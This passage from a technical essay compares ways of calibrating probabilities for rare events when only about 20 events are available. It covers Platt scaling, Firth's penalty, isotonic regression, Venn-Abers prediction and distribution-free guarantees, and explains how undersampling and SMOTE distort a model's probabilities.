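| 0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 1.55 |

At x = −2, the odds could be four times the estimate or a quarter of it, and estimating them as precisely as at x = 1 would take ten times as many events.

An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of four may still be better than one from counting events directly. At a base rate of 0.1%, the true probability at x = −2 is 0.008%, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.002% to 0.033%. In a set of 20,000 cases, only about 455 would score below −2. Those cases would almost certainly include no events, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.66%. The curve's upper bound is 20 times lower. This improvement comes entirely from assuming that the line fitted to the events stays straight in a region that has none, and the interval doesn't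 allow for the possibility that it bends.

Owen's results explain the size of the slope error. When non-events have a standard normal distribution and vastly outnumber the events, the fitted slope approaches the average score of the events. With a single event with a score of 1, Owen obtained a slope of 1.57 with 10 non-events, 1.07 with 100 and 1.0003 with 100,000. In this limit, the slope from 20 events is the average of 20 scores with a standard deviation of 1, so its standard error is 0.22.

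One bad label can therefore do considerable harm. If an event with a score of 1 is replaced by a non-event with a score of −3 that has been mislabelled as an event, the average of the 20 scores falls by 0.2, the slope falls by the same amount, and the estimated odds at x = −2 rise by almost 80%.

*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt scaling's probabilities become calibrated as the calibration set grows. This supports the method when events are plentiful, but it is no reason to trust a slope estimated from 20 events.

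### Softened targets

Platt was worried about overfitting and did not use labels of 1 and 0 as the targets. With N₊ events and N₋ non-events, his targets are

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for an event and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a non-event

The first is the standard Bayesian estimate of a probability after N₊ successes in N₊ trials, starting from the belief that every value is equally likely. The second applies the same reasoning to the non-events. Both keep a finite set of labels from pushing the fitted probabilities to 0 or 1.

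For balanced data the change is slight and symmetrical. In the example, an event has a target of 21/22, or 0.955, and a non-event has a target of 1/19,982, or 0.00005. The second number looks negligible, but there are 19,980 non-events, and together their targets add up to almost exactly one event. The events lose about 0.9 in return. The total stays close to 20, but nearly one event has moved to wherever the non-events are:

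| Group, by score | Events | Sum of softened targets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 2.81 | +40% |
| Middle | 6 | 5.82 | −3% |
| Highest | 12 | 11.46 | −5% |

A safeguard against overfitting thus raises the smallest probabilities, which users of a rare-event model may care about most. The lowest 9,000 cases had no events but receive the equivalent of 0.45 of an event.

A fitted curve cannot follow each group separately, so softened targets change its probabilities less. If the scores equal the group frequencies before the fit, Platt scaling on log odds with softened targets has a slope of 0.96. It raises the lowest group's probability by about 24%, from 0.011% to 0.014%, and lowers the highest group's from 12% to 11.2%. With only 20 events, this shift is small compared with the random error, but it is systematic, and collecting more non-events will not remove it.

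Software and papers differ on whether to soften the targets. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* treats softened targets as optional, while the study of language models and scientific evidence fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the observed outcomes. Both procedures are called Platt scaling, so anyone comparing very small probabilities from two programs should check which targets each one uses.

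### When the scores separate the events

The softening that *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) leaves to the analyst also keeps the slope finite. When every event has a higher score than every non-event, which statisticians call separation, a steeper curve always fits the labels better. In ordinary Platt scaling, the slope then goes to infinity, and the fitted curve becomes a step that gives 0 to all cases on one side and 1 to all cases on the other. Lin and colleagues prove that with softened targets, the loss always has a finite minimum.

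Separation is most likely when events are few and the model ranks well. Fitted risks can also become extreme before separation is complete. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, simulated logistic regressions with ten predictors and a sample size calculated from a standard planning formula. At an AUC of 0.90, extreme fitted risks were common even though the software reported convergence.

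Owen describes two related failures that appear as the number of non-events grows. In one example, the non-events' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two events score 0.5 and 2. The classes overlap, but the events' average score of 1.25 is higher than any non-event's score. The slope rises from 2.85 with 10 non-events to 9.54 with 100,000, without leveling off. In the other example, the non-events' scores have a very heavy tail, so a few are enormous. The slope then shrinks toward zero, and the curve gives every case nearly the same probability.

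There are several remedies for separation, and they disagree about small probabilities. Suppose a model gives 1,998 cases a probability of 0.01% and two cases 10%, and only those two turn out to be events. Platt scaling on log odds then gives:

| Method | Slope | Probability for the 1,998 cases | Probability for the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | infinite | 0 | 100% |
| Softened targets | 1.24 | 0.050% | 75% |
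| Firth's penalty | 1.41 | 0.025% | 83% |
| Firth's penalty, intercept refitted | 1.41 | 0.020% | 80% |
| Slope fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.060% | 40% |

The rule of three puts the upper limit on risk for the 1,998 cases at 0.15%, so the data cannot rule out any of these values. The four remedies give values that differ threefold only because their assumptions differ.

Firth's penalty multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, the sum of π(1 − π)x′x over all cases. As the slope goes to infinity, every predicted probability π approaches 0 or 1 and the determinant approaches zero. The penalized likelihood therefore also approaches zero, which keeps the estimated slope finite. In this example the penalty has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event at each score. Refitting the intercept afterwards lowers all the probabilities so that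 their sum matches the observed number of events. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) uses both the penalty and the refit for trials in which separation would otherwise stop the analysis. The refit can lower the larger group's probabilities too far. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, with 5 events among 100 cases and 1 among 5 others, it puts the risk of the 100 at 4.86%, slightly below the 5% observed.

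**Priors.** A prior distribution on the slope also rules out infinite values. Puhr and colleagues tested several, along with ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the slopes. Ridge regression had the smallest prediction error in all but one of their scenarios, but it strongly overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. It pulls the slopes toward zero, where every case has the same probability. (The simulations leave open how well any of these methods copes with separation, because Puhr and colleagues excluded the few datasets in which it occurred.)

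For recalibration, a slope of 1 is a more sensible center for the prior than 0, because it leaves the spread of the model's log odds unchanged. In the normal example with 20 events, a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.22 contains as much information about the slope as the events do. It narrows the 95% range at x = −2 from a factor of 4.0 to one of 2.8, provided the true slope is near 1. A prior on the intercept is useful when an outside source, such as a national register, gives the base rate more precisely than 20 events can.

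With very few events, even two parameters may be too many. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) fitted a separate Platt curve for each of 14 diagnostic classes. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell for the three largest classes, which had 50 to 144 patients, but rose for ten of the eleven classes with 8 to 38. After fitting, it was about 4.5 percentage points for the two classes with 8 patients, although each made up only 1.5% of the patients. Predicting the base rate for everyone would have done better on this measure. ECE is noisy in such small classes, but noise alone is unlikely to explain ten increases out of eleven.

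Fixing the slope at 1 removes the term (x − 1)²/events from the variance, so with 20 events the odds are known to within a factor of 1.55 at every score. But it adds a bias if the true slope is not 1. When the true slope differs from 1 by d, the log odds at score x are off by about d(x − 1), which adds d²(x − 1)² to the squared error. Both terms are proportional to (x − 1)², so fixing the slope is better at nearly every score when d is smaller than 1/√events, and worse when it is larger. With 20 events, the one-parameter correction is better if the true slope is between about 0.78 and 1.22. With 200 events, the slope must be between 0.93 and 1.07. An undersampled model that is otherwise sound needs a slope of 1, which is inside both ranges, while the Naive Bayes model that counts its evidence twice needs a slope of 0.5, which is well outside them.

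## The case for letting the data choose the curve

Platt scaling always returns a logistic curve, whether the analyst fixes the slope or fits it. If the true relation between score and risk has another shape, more data will not remove the error. For example, three equally large groups of cases might have scores evenly spaced on the log odds scale and true risks of 0.05%, 0.05% and 5%. A model could produce this pattern if its score is barely related to risk until some warning sign appears. Even with unlimited data, Platt scaling would give the groups probabilities of 0.004%, 0.14% and 4.95%. The total number of expected events is right, but the lowest-scoring group's probability is 13 times too low.

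Some statisticians therefore think analysts are not justified in assuming a shape for the curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk, and with enough data it would recover all three risks above. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, recommend it for insurance pricing because it has no settings to tune and needs only a model that ranks cases correctly.

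### Pooling adjacent violators

Isotonic regression picks the non-decreasing function with the highest likelihood. That function also minimizes the squared error, so analysts get the same fit whether they prefer the Brier score or log loss.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function. It sorts the cases by score and uses each case's own label, 0 or 1, as a first estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the two violate the required order, so the algorithm pools them into a block and replaces both estimates with their average. A block counts as one unit, weighted by its number of cases, and may have to be pooled again. Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, point out that each merger reduces the number of blocks by one, so the procedure must end.

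Here it is applied to a dozen labelled scores:

| Score | Label | After the first pass | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

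In three places an event comes just before a non-event, and the first pass pools each of these pairs to 1/2. Two violations remain. The pair at 0.15 and 0.21 has a higher value than the 0 at 0.26, so all three cases get 1/3. The 1 at 0.48 is higher than the 1/2 of the pair that follows it, so those three cases get 2/3. The values now never decrease, so the algorithm stops.

Each final value is the observed frequency of events in its block, so the fit is perfectly calibrated on the data used to produce it. When a new score falls between two blocks, Vovk and Petej use the value at the nearest old score, while Wüthrich and Ziegel average the two neighboring values.

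### What 20 events allow

Every step above zero begins with an event, because the algorithm only joins a higher value to a lower one that follows it, so a block that starts with a non-event contains only non-events. So 20 events allow at most 20 steps above zero, or 21 distinct values including zero, however many non-events there are. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that n cases allow at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) distinct values. For 20,000 cases that is roughly 650, so when events are rare, the number of events sets a much tighter limit.

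In the 20,000-case example, every case that scores below the lowest-scoring event gets a probability of exactly 0. That includes the lowest 9,000 cases, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit on risk of 1 in 3,000. The highest-scoring case is an event, so it gets a probability of 1, although only 12% of the top 100 cases are events.

If an event later occurs where the forecast is 0, the log loss is infinite. A new event is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 earlier events by score, so it has about a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below all of them, where the forecast is 0. If the analyst tests the fit on a second dataset with 20 events, the lowest-scoring of the 40 events is equally likely to be in either set, so the chance of an infinite log loss is about 50%. It would still be about 50% if each dataset had 2,000 events. Vovk and Petej found an infinite log loss for isotonic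 regression in all their experiments.

### Why the relative error shrinks so slowly

Away from the ends, isotonic regression estimates the risk at a score from a block of neighboring cases. A wide block has more events and so less random error, but it averages over cases whose risks differ. To see how these two errors balance, measure a case's position by the share of events that score below it. With N events in total, a block of width h then contains about hN events, and its relative random error is 1/√(hN). If the log of the risk rises by g per unit of position, the risk varies across the block by a relative amount of about gh. The best width makes the two errors about equal:

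1/√(hN) = gh, so h = (g²N)^(−1/3), and each error is (g/N)^(1/3)

The relative error is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of events, so halving it takes eight times as many events. With Platt scaling, halving the random error takes four times as many. Wüthrich and Ziegel mention the same cube-root rate for a related method, but they state it in terms of the number of cases. We use the number of events instead because it determines the random error when events are rare.

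The earlier example with normally distributed scores shows the drawback of this. The events had a mean score of 1, and the log odds rose by 1 per unit of score. g is about 2.5 at a score of 1, where events are dense, and about 18.5 at a score of −1, where they are sparse.

| Events | Isotonic, score 1 | Platt, score 1 | Isotonic, score −1 | Platt, score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 22% | 97% | 50% |
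| 200 | 23% | 7% | 45% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 2% | 21% | 5% |

(The isotonic figures are rough, since the argument gives the rate more reliably than the constant.)

At a score of 1, isotonic regression needs one or two hundred events to be as precise as Platt scaling is with 20. At a score of −1, the best block would contain only about one of the 20 events. But this comparison favors Platt scaling because the logistic shape is exactly right in this example. In the three-group example at the start of this section, Platt scaling stays wrong by a factor of 13 while the isotonic error keeps shrinking.

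### Histogram binning

Histogram binning is a simpler way to avoid assuming a shape. The analyst chooses the number of bins, sorts the cases by score, divides them equally among the bins, and gives each case its bin's observed frequency. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (Van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) points out that the fit repeats the labels if each bin holds one case and gives every case the base rate if there is only one bin.

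Bins of equal size work badly for rare events. With ten bins of 2,000 cases in the example, the top bin combines the 100 highest-scoring cases with the 1,900 in the middle group. That bin has 18 events, so every case in it gets a probability of 0.9%. This is 13 times too low for the highest group, judging by its observed frequency, and nearly three times too high for the middle one. The other nine bins contain only two events in total, so at least seven of them get a probability of 0. Isotonic regression does better near the top because it places its steps where the events are.

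An analyst could instead give each bin the same number of events, but the boundaries would then depend on the outcomes, so the guarantees for histogram binning described below would no longer apply. Bins chosen from the outcomes can also be unstable. Wüthrich and Ziegel tried a tree-based method that chooses bins this way on 683 insurance claims and got four bins with one random seed and eight with another.

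### Venn-Abers prediction

Vovk and Petej's method, Venn-Abers prediction, fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, adding the case to the calibration set first with the label 0 and then with the label 1. The fitted values at the new case are p₀ and p₁. In the dozen scores above, a new case with a score of 0.37 would fall between the event at 0.33 and the non-event at 0.41. With the label 0, it belongs to a block of three cases with one event, so p₀ is 1/3. With the label 1, the block has two events, so p₁ is 2/3. Ordinary isotonic regression gives 1/2. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how much a single label can change the estimate, and van der Laan and Alaa note that it is larger when the calibration set is small.

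If the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same source, one of the method's two numbers is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. The number selected is p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it does not. When the new case is added with its true label, it is equally likely to be any member of its block, and the block's value is the share of its members that are events. So whenever the selected number is p, the chance of an event is p.

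This guarantee is weaker than it may sound:

- Nobody can tell which of the two numbers is the calibrated one until the outcome is known.
- The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, as van der Laan and Alaa stress, and may fail for the one in hand.
- The model must not have been trained on the calibration cases. Vovk and Petej construct a counterexample for a simplified version that reuses them.

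The interval from p₀ to p₁ need not contain the true probability. Vovk and Petej mention a trivial method that has the same guarantee. It doesn't use the scores, but adds the new case to the whole dataset and calculates the base rate twice, with the case labeled 0 and then 1. In the 20,000-case example, it gives 20/20,001 and 21/20,001, or 0.100% and 0.105%, for every case. The observed frequencies in the three groups are 0.011%, 0.32% and 12%, all far outside this interval. The interval is also much narrower than the confidence interval for the base rate, which runs from 0.061% to 0.15%.

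Venn-Abers intervals can fail in the same way at the low end. Suppose the lowest-scoring event in the example ranks 9,001st from the bottom. A new case that scores below all the others then has p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1/9,001, or 0.011%. Yet if the lowest 9,000 cases had a true risk of 0.02%, they would still have a 17% chance of containing no events. At the high end, a new case that scores above all the others has p₁ = 1. The method pools a new non-event with the event just below it, so p₀, the bottom of the interval, is at least 50% even though the observed frequency in that region is 12%.

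Users who need a single probability can combine the two numbers. For log loss, Vovk and Petej propose

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

With this value, the extra loss compared with using the number that matches the outcome is the same whichever outcome occurs. The value is never exactly 0 or 1, so the log loss stays finite. When both numbers are small, p is almost equal to p₁, the higher of the two.

The formula is closely related to Platt's softened targets. If a block has a events among N cases and the new case joins it without changing its boundaries, then p₀ = a/(N + 1) and p₁ = (a + 1)/(N + 1). Combining them gives (a + 1)/(N + 2), the estimate Platt used for his targets. In practice, the new case often does change the boundaries. Across the lowest 9,000 cases in the example, the combined probabilities add up to between 1.4 and 1.9 events, depending on where the second event lies, but on average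 only about one of the next 20 events would score below all of the first 20. The method avoids probabilities of zero, but here it probably overestimates the smallest risks.

### Repairing the ends of the curve

Analysts who use ordinary isotonic regression have three common ways to deal with probabilities of 0 and 1.

The simplest way to avoid predictions of 0 and 1 is clipping, which replaces 0 with a small constant and 1 with a number just below 1. Vovk and Petej call modifications of this kind somewhat arbitrary. One event among the cases clipped from 0 adds 13.8 to the total log loss if the constant is one in a million, and 34.5 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. The group frequencies have a total log loss of about 98 on all 20,000 cases. A comparison of two methods can therefore depend on a constant chosen for convenience.

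Smoothing adds artificial cases to each block. With one extra event and one extra non-event, the lowest 9,000 cases get 0.011% and the top case gets 67%. An analyst might instead add 1,000 cases, including one event, to match the base rate. The lowest cases then get 0.010%, but the top case gets only 0.2%. If the other 99 cases in the highest group form one block with 11 events, that block gets 1.1%, more than the top case, so the analyst has to pool again.

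The third option is to merge the blocks at the ends with their neighbors. Wüthrich and Ziegel recommend checking both ends by eye because isotonic regression tends to overfit there. In their model of motorcycle insurance claim sizes, the highest of 23 steps was based on a single observation, so they merged it with the step below. In the 20,000-case example, merging the lowest 9,000 cases with the next 9,000 gives them all an estimated probability of 2/18,000, or 0.011%.

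Smoothing and merging thus give almost the same answer for the lowest cases, but this agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. Both methods in effect assign about one event to these 9,000 cases. If the true risk were ten times lower, the data would most likely have been the same.

A stricter rule would require a minimum number of events in every step. If the minimum is five, 20 events allow at most four steps, each with a relative error of about 45% or less. Such a curve is only slightly more flexible than a Platt curve.

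### Guarantees without an assumed shape

Binning and isotonic regression have a theoretical advantage over Platt scaling. Their calibration error has proven limits that are distribution-free, meaning the limits hold for any relation between score and risk, as long as the cases are independent draws from one source.

Platt scaling cannot have a useful guarantee of this kind. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved this for every one-to-one correction, meaning one that always gives different scores different probabilities. With continuous scores, no score occurs twice, so the data look the same whether every case has a 50% risk or half of the scores always lead to an event and the other half never do, in a pattern too fine to see. A guarantee has to hold in both situations, so at 90% confidence its error bound can never be below 20 percentage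 points, even with unlimited data.

The theorem does not show that any particular Platt curve is wrong. It relies on extremely irregular relations between score and risk, which few analysts would expect in practice. It is also weaker when events are rare. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a version for the expected calibration error (ECE). This version rules out a guarantee for one-to-one corrections only if the guaranteed ECE is smaller than the average variance of the outcome, which cannot exceed the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, it therefore does not rule out a guarantee of 0.1 percentage points. But such a guarantee would be worthless, since a forecast of zero for every case also has an ECE of 0.1 points.

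For histogram binning, the main result comes from Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*. The original method uses the same data to set the bin boundaries and estimate the frequencies. Earlier guarantees covered only a later version that splits the data between the two steps. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that, with ten bins, this version needs about 17,500 cases to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points at 90% confidence. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that a constant in the proof could be reduced to 100, while the published proof needs at least 2,000. With 2,000, setting the boundaries alone would take about 166,000 cases.

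They then proved that splitting the data is unnecessary. Once the scores of a few cases have fixed the boundaries, the labels of the other cases in each bin still behave like independent draws. Without splitting, 2,900 cases are enough for the guarantee to hold in all ten bins at once. With n cases, B bins and a failure probability of α, every bin's forecast is within

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

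of the true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. For 20,000 cases, ten bins and 90% confidence, this is √(5.30/3,998), or 3.6 percentage points.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a margin of 3.6 points is almost uninformative, because a bin without events could have a true risk of up to 3.6%, 36 times the base rate. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points, half the base rate, would take about 106 million cases.

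The bound is so loose because it allows for the variance of an outcome with a 50% risk. The earlier paper by Gupta and colleagues gives a bound for fixed bins that uses the observed variance instead. For a bin with no events among 2,000 cases, that bound's margin is 0.86 percentage points. An exact binomial calculation, with the same allowance for ten bins, gives an upper limit of 0.26%. Gupta and Ramdas tried exact intervals on credit-card defaults and found almost no improvement, but defaults are far more common than the events in this example.

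Isotonic regression had no comparable guarantee until July 2026, when Rossellini and colleagues published what they believe is the first useful one. They show that its ECE falls to zero at least as fast as n^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. At this rate, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many cases. The proof combines the limit on the number of steps with a bound on the error in any interval of scores. Rossellini and colleagues expect the true rate to be faster, perhaps n^(−1/3) when risk does rise with the score.

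The bound can also use the actual number of steps. With 21 steps, 20,000 cases and 90% confidence, it comes to 86 percentage points. Here it is alongside the others:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Limit for 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bins, Gupta and Ramdas | Every bin | 3.6 points |
| Ten fixed bins, Gupta and colleagues | A bin with 2,000 cases and no events | 0.86 points |
| Ten fixed bins, Angelopoulos and colleagues | ECE, averaged over calibration sets | 1.6 points |
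| Isotonic regression, Rossellini and colleagues | ECE | 86 points |
| Forecasting zero for every case | ECE | 0.1 points |

The last row needs no theorem, because always forecasting zero gives an ECE equal to the base rate. That row has the lowest limit in the table, although the forecast is useless. The theorems show that binning and isotonic regression become calibrated as data accumulate, but not that either method gives usable small probabilities with 20 events.

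Another weakness of guarantees for the ECE is that they can hold even when small blocks have large errors. In their credit-card experiments, Gupta and Ramdas found that isotonic regression performed well for most cases but failed when every predicted value had to be accurate. Its smallest blocks had the largest errors. With rare events, the top block may contain only one case.

### What a guarantee of relative error would require

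All these limits are additive, meaning they bound the error in percentage points. For a rare event, a useful guarantee would bound the relative error.

If the base rate is known to be low, a relative version of the ECE bound is easy to derive. The variance of a bin's frequency is at most its risk divided by its number of cases. Adding up the typical errors over all the bins gives an average ECE of at most

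base rate × √(number of bins / number of events)

With ten bins and 20 events, this is 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for forecasting zero every time. Reducing it to a tenth of the base rate would take 1,000 events, however many cases there are. But this is an average, and most of it comes from the bins with the most events, so the lowest bins could be wrong by any factor without affecting it much.

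A guarantee for every bin is harder. To keep the relative error within 50% in all ten bins at 90% confidence, the variance-based bound of Gupta and colleagues requires about 100 events per bin. Exact intervals reduce this to about 40. In the example, the lowest nine bins average one event per 9,000 cases, so each would need about 360,000 cases to reach 40 events, and all ten together would need 3.6 million.

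Without a lower limit on the risk, no fixed number of cases is enough to guarantee a small relative error. If a bin has no events, a forecast of zero has a relative error of 100% whenever the true risk is above zero. Any positive forecast is at least ten times too high if the true risk is small enough, and a bin with a risk that small would almost always have no events. The analyst must either assume a minimum risk or keep collecting cases until every bin has enough events. Collecting 40 events takes about 40,000 cases if the risk is 0.1%, and about 40 million if it is one in a million.

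Once the data have been collected, the same calculation limits the number of bins. If 20 events are split equally between two bins, the upper limit for each bin is 84% above its observed frequency. A single bin with all 20 events meets the 50% target at 90% confidence, but it assigns the base rate to every case.

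## The case for protecting the model's own probabilities

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both use scarce events to correct a model's inaccurate scores. People who hold the third view argue that analysts cause much of the miscalibration in rare-event models by training on data in which events are far more common than in reality. In their view, a model trained on the true proportions would need little correction, and correcting a model afterward may not fully remove the miscalibration.

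Analysts change the proportions for an understandable reason. If one case in a thousand is an event, a classifier that labels every case a non-event is right 99.9% of the time, and a learner that minimizes errors may end up doing just that. Rebalancing makes events and non-events about equally frequent in the training data. Undersampling does this by discarding non-events, and random oversampling does it by copying events. SMOTE (the synthetic minority oversampling technique) adds artificial events instead. It takes a real event xᵢ, picks one of the five events most similar to it, xⱼ, and creates a new event at

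xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing SMOTE. From a random sample of 300 applications, they estimate that 37% rebalance the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. Rebalancing before the split can hide the miscalibration, because events are then as overrepresented in the test set as in the training set, so the inflated probabilities look right.

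### The exact correction after undersampling

For undersampling, simple algebra gives the size of the distortion. Suppose the analyst keeps every event and a random share k of the non-events. Among many cases with true probability p, a fraction p are events, and all of these stay. The other 1 − p are non-events, and k(1 − p) of them stay. A model that fits the reduced data perfectly therefore returns

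g = p / (p + k(1 − p))

Its odds, g/(1 − g), equal p/(k(1 − p)), so the true odds are k times the model's odds. Solving for p gives

p = gk / (1 − g + gk)

On the log odds scale, this adds log k to every score, which is the intercept shift mentioned earlier. (Giving each event 1/k times the weight of a non-event distorts the fit in the same way, and the same formula corrects it.)

In the 20,000-case example, suppose the analyst keeps 1% of the non-events, about 200, and the model learns the reduced data perfectly. A case with an output of 50% then has a true probability of 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 0.99%. For the three groups, taking the observed frequencies as the true risks:

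| Group, by score | True risk | Model's output | Output ÷ true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.011% | 1.1% | 99 |
| Middle | 0.32% | 24% | 76 |
| Highest | 12% | 93% | 8 |

The uncorrected outputs add up to 748 expected events instead of 20. Adding log(0.01), or −4.6, to the log odds of each output restores all three risks exactly. Dividing every output by the same number would not work, because the ratios in the last column range from 8 to 99.

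The formula needs no events to estimate k, because the analyst knows it from building the training set. This avoids the relative error of about 22% that an intercept estimated from 20 events would have. The output g still depends on how many events the model was trained on, but discarding non-events loses little precision as long as several remain for each event.

### Rebalancing in simulations

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the damage for logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. In each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets and fitted models to the original data and to three rebalanced versions. They then tested the models on 100,000 new cases with the original base rate.

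Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to a model's log odds to make its probabilities right on average. For a fully balanced training set, the formula predicts an intercept of about log k, where k is the ratio of events to non-events:

| Events in the original data | Predicted intercept | Median intercept after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
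| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

An intercept of −4.5 means that the predicted odds are 90 times too high. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, so it did not improve ranking.

Most of this damage was easy to repair. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted the intercept on the original training data, the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, with one exception. In that case, undersampling had left about 25 events and 25 non-events for 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed because the predictors separated the two classes. But shifting the intercept cannot change the slope, so the probabilities that SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, copying had made too extreme remained too extreme.

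In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six learning methods, including random forests, support vector machines and two methods with rebalancing built in. They combined each method with each of four rebalancing procedures and also with none, which gave 30 models in each of 18 scenarios. Events made up 50%, 20% or 2% of cases. On average, no model trained on rebalanced data was better calibrated than the models trained without any rebalancing.

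Undersampling without correction can make Brier scores much worse. In the main scenario with 2% events, models trained without rebalancing scored 0.02, while undersampled ones scored between 0.17 and 0.22. Always forecasting zero also scores 0.02 at this base rate, so that score doesn't show that the models without rebalancing were good. Their calibration curves varied widely between simulated datasets, which had only about 36 events among about 1,800 training cases. Leaving the data alone avoided the systematic overestimate but not the random error from having so few events.

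Carriero and colleagues also conclude that the miscalibration was "not always able to be corrected with re-calibration". This finding applies only to recalibration of the intercept, which cannot correct a wrong slope as Platt scaling can. Even with this correction, the Brier scores of the different models became similar. In a few scenarios, undersampled support vector machines and random forests ended up slightly better calibrated than the same methods trained on the original data.

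A case study with real patients gave similar results. Carriero and colleagues trained the 30 models on 976 intensive-care patients, 166 of whom died within 90 days of admission, and tested them on 33,122 others. Every model that involved rebalancing overestimated the risk of death, including the random forest with copied events, which had often been well calibrated in the simulations.

### Why the formula fails for random forests

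The formula is exact only if g is the true probability in the undersampled data. Logistic regression can come close to this when its assumed shape is right, but a random forest often does not. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. At each split, a tree can choose only from a random subset of the predictors, whose size the analyst sets.

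Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, applied the formula to random forests that predict wildfires in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta. Each case was one day in one 10-by-10-kilometer square, and 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They varied the share of non-events kept for training (1% to 10%) and the number of predictors available at each split (1 to 15). The largest corrected forecast of the total number of fires for 2012 to 2016 was more than 40% above the smallest, although neither setting should affect that total.

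The number of predictors the trees can choose from matters because the correction greatly enlarges small differences near 100%. With more predictors, the trees are more alike and the forest's outputs become slightly more extreme. In a simulation with k = 0.03, the highest output was 95.2% when the trees chose from two predictors and 98.4% when they chose from ten. The correction turned these into 37% and 65%. The odds already differed threefold before the correction, although the probabilities were only 3.2 percentage points apart.

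Near the top of the range, a few votes can change the corrected probability a lot. If all 500 trees fit their training data without error, each in effect votes 0 or 1. With k = 0.01, a case with 490 votes gets a corrected probability of 33%, and a case with 499 votes gets 83%. At the bottom of the range, one vote gives 0.002% and no votes give exactly zero.

Phelps and colleagues found a second problem in the trees themselves. In one simulation with 2.1% events, single trees trained on all the data overestimated the average risk by 23%. The overestimate was at most about 4% when the predictors had normal distributions, and it did not appear in some other versions of the wildfire model, so no fixed adjustment will remove it. They recommend corrections that can learn a model's particular errors, such as beta calibration or modified forms of Platt scaling. However, fitting these corrections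 requires events, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why it fails for SMOTE

Random undersampling reduces the number of non-events without changing what events or non-events look like. SMOTE does change what events look like, because it creates artificial events by interpolating between real ones. These artificial events never fall outside the range of the real ones and tend to lie closer to the middle of it.

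Suppose, in the earlier example with normally distributed scores averaging 1 for events and 0 for non-events, that there are many events and SMOTE pairs them at random. For a given λ, an artificial event then has a normal distribution with variance (1 − λ)² + λ², compared with 1 for a real event. This variance lies between 1/2 and 1 depending on λ, so the artificial events follow a mixture of normal distributions. When the base rate is 0.1%, nearly all the events in the balanced data are artificial. Averaging the density over λ shows that a model that learned this mixture perfectly would, after the intercept shift, give odds about 25% too high at a score of 1 and too low by a factor of about 4.7 at a score of −2. SMOTE actually pairs each event with a near neighbor, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it has the same direction. It is also consistent with the slopes that van den Goorbergh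 and colleagues found, because events that look more alike are easier to separate from non-events, which makes the fitted probabilities too extreme.

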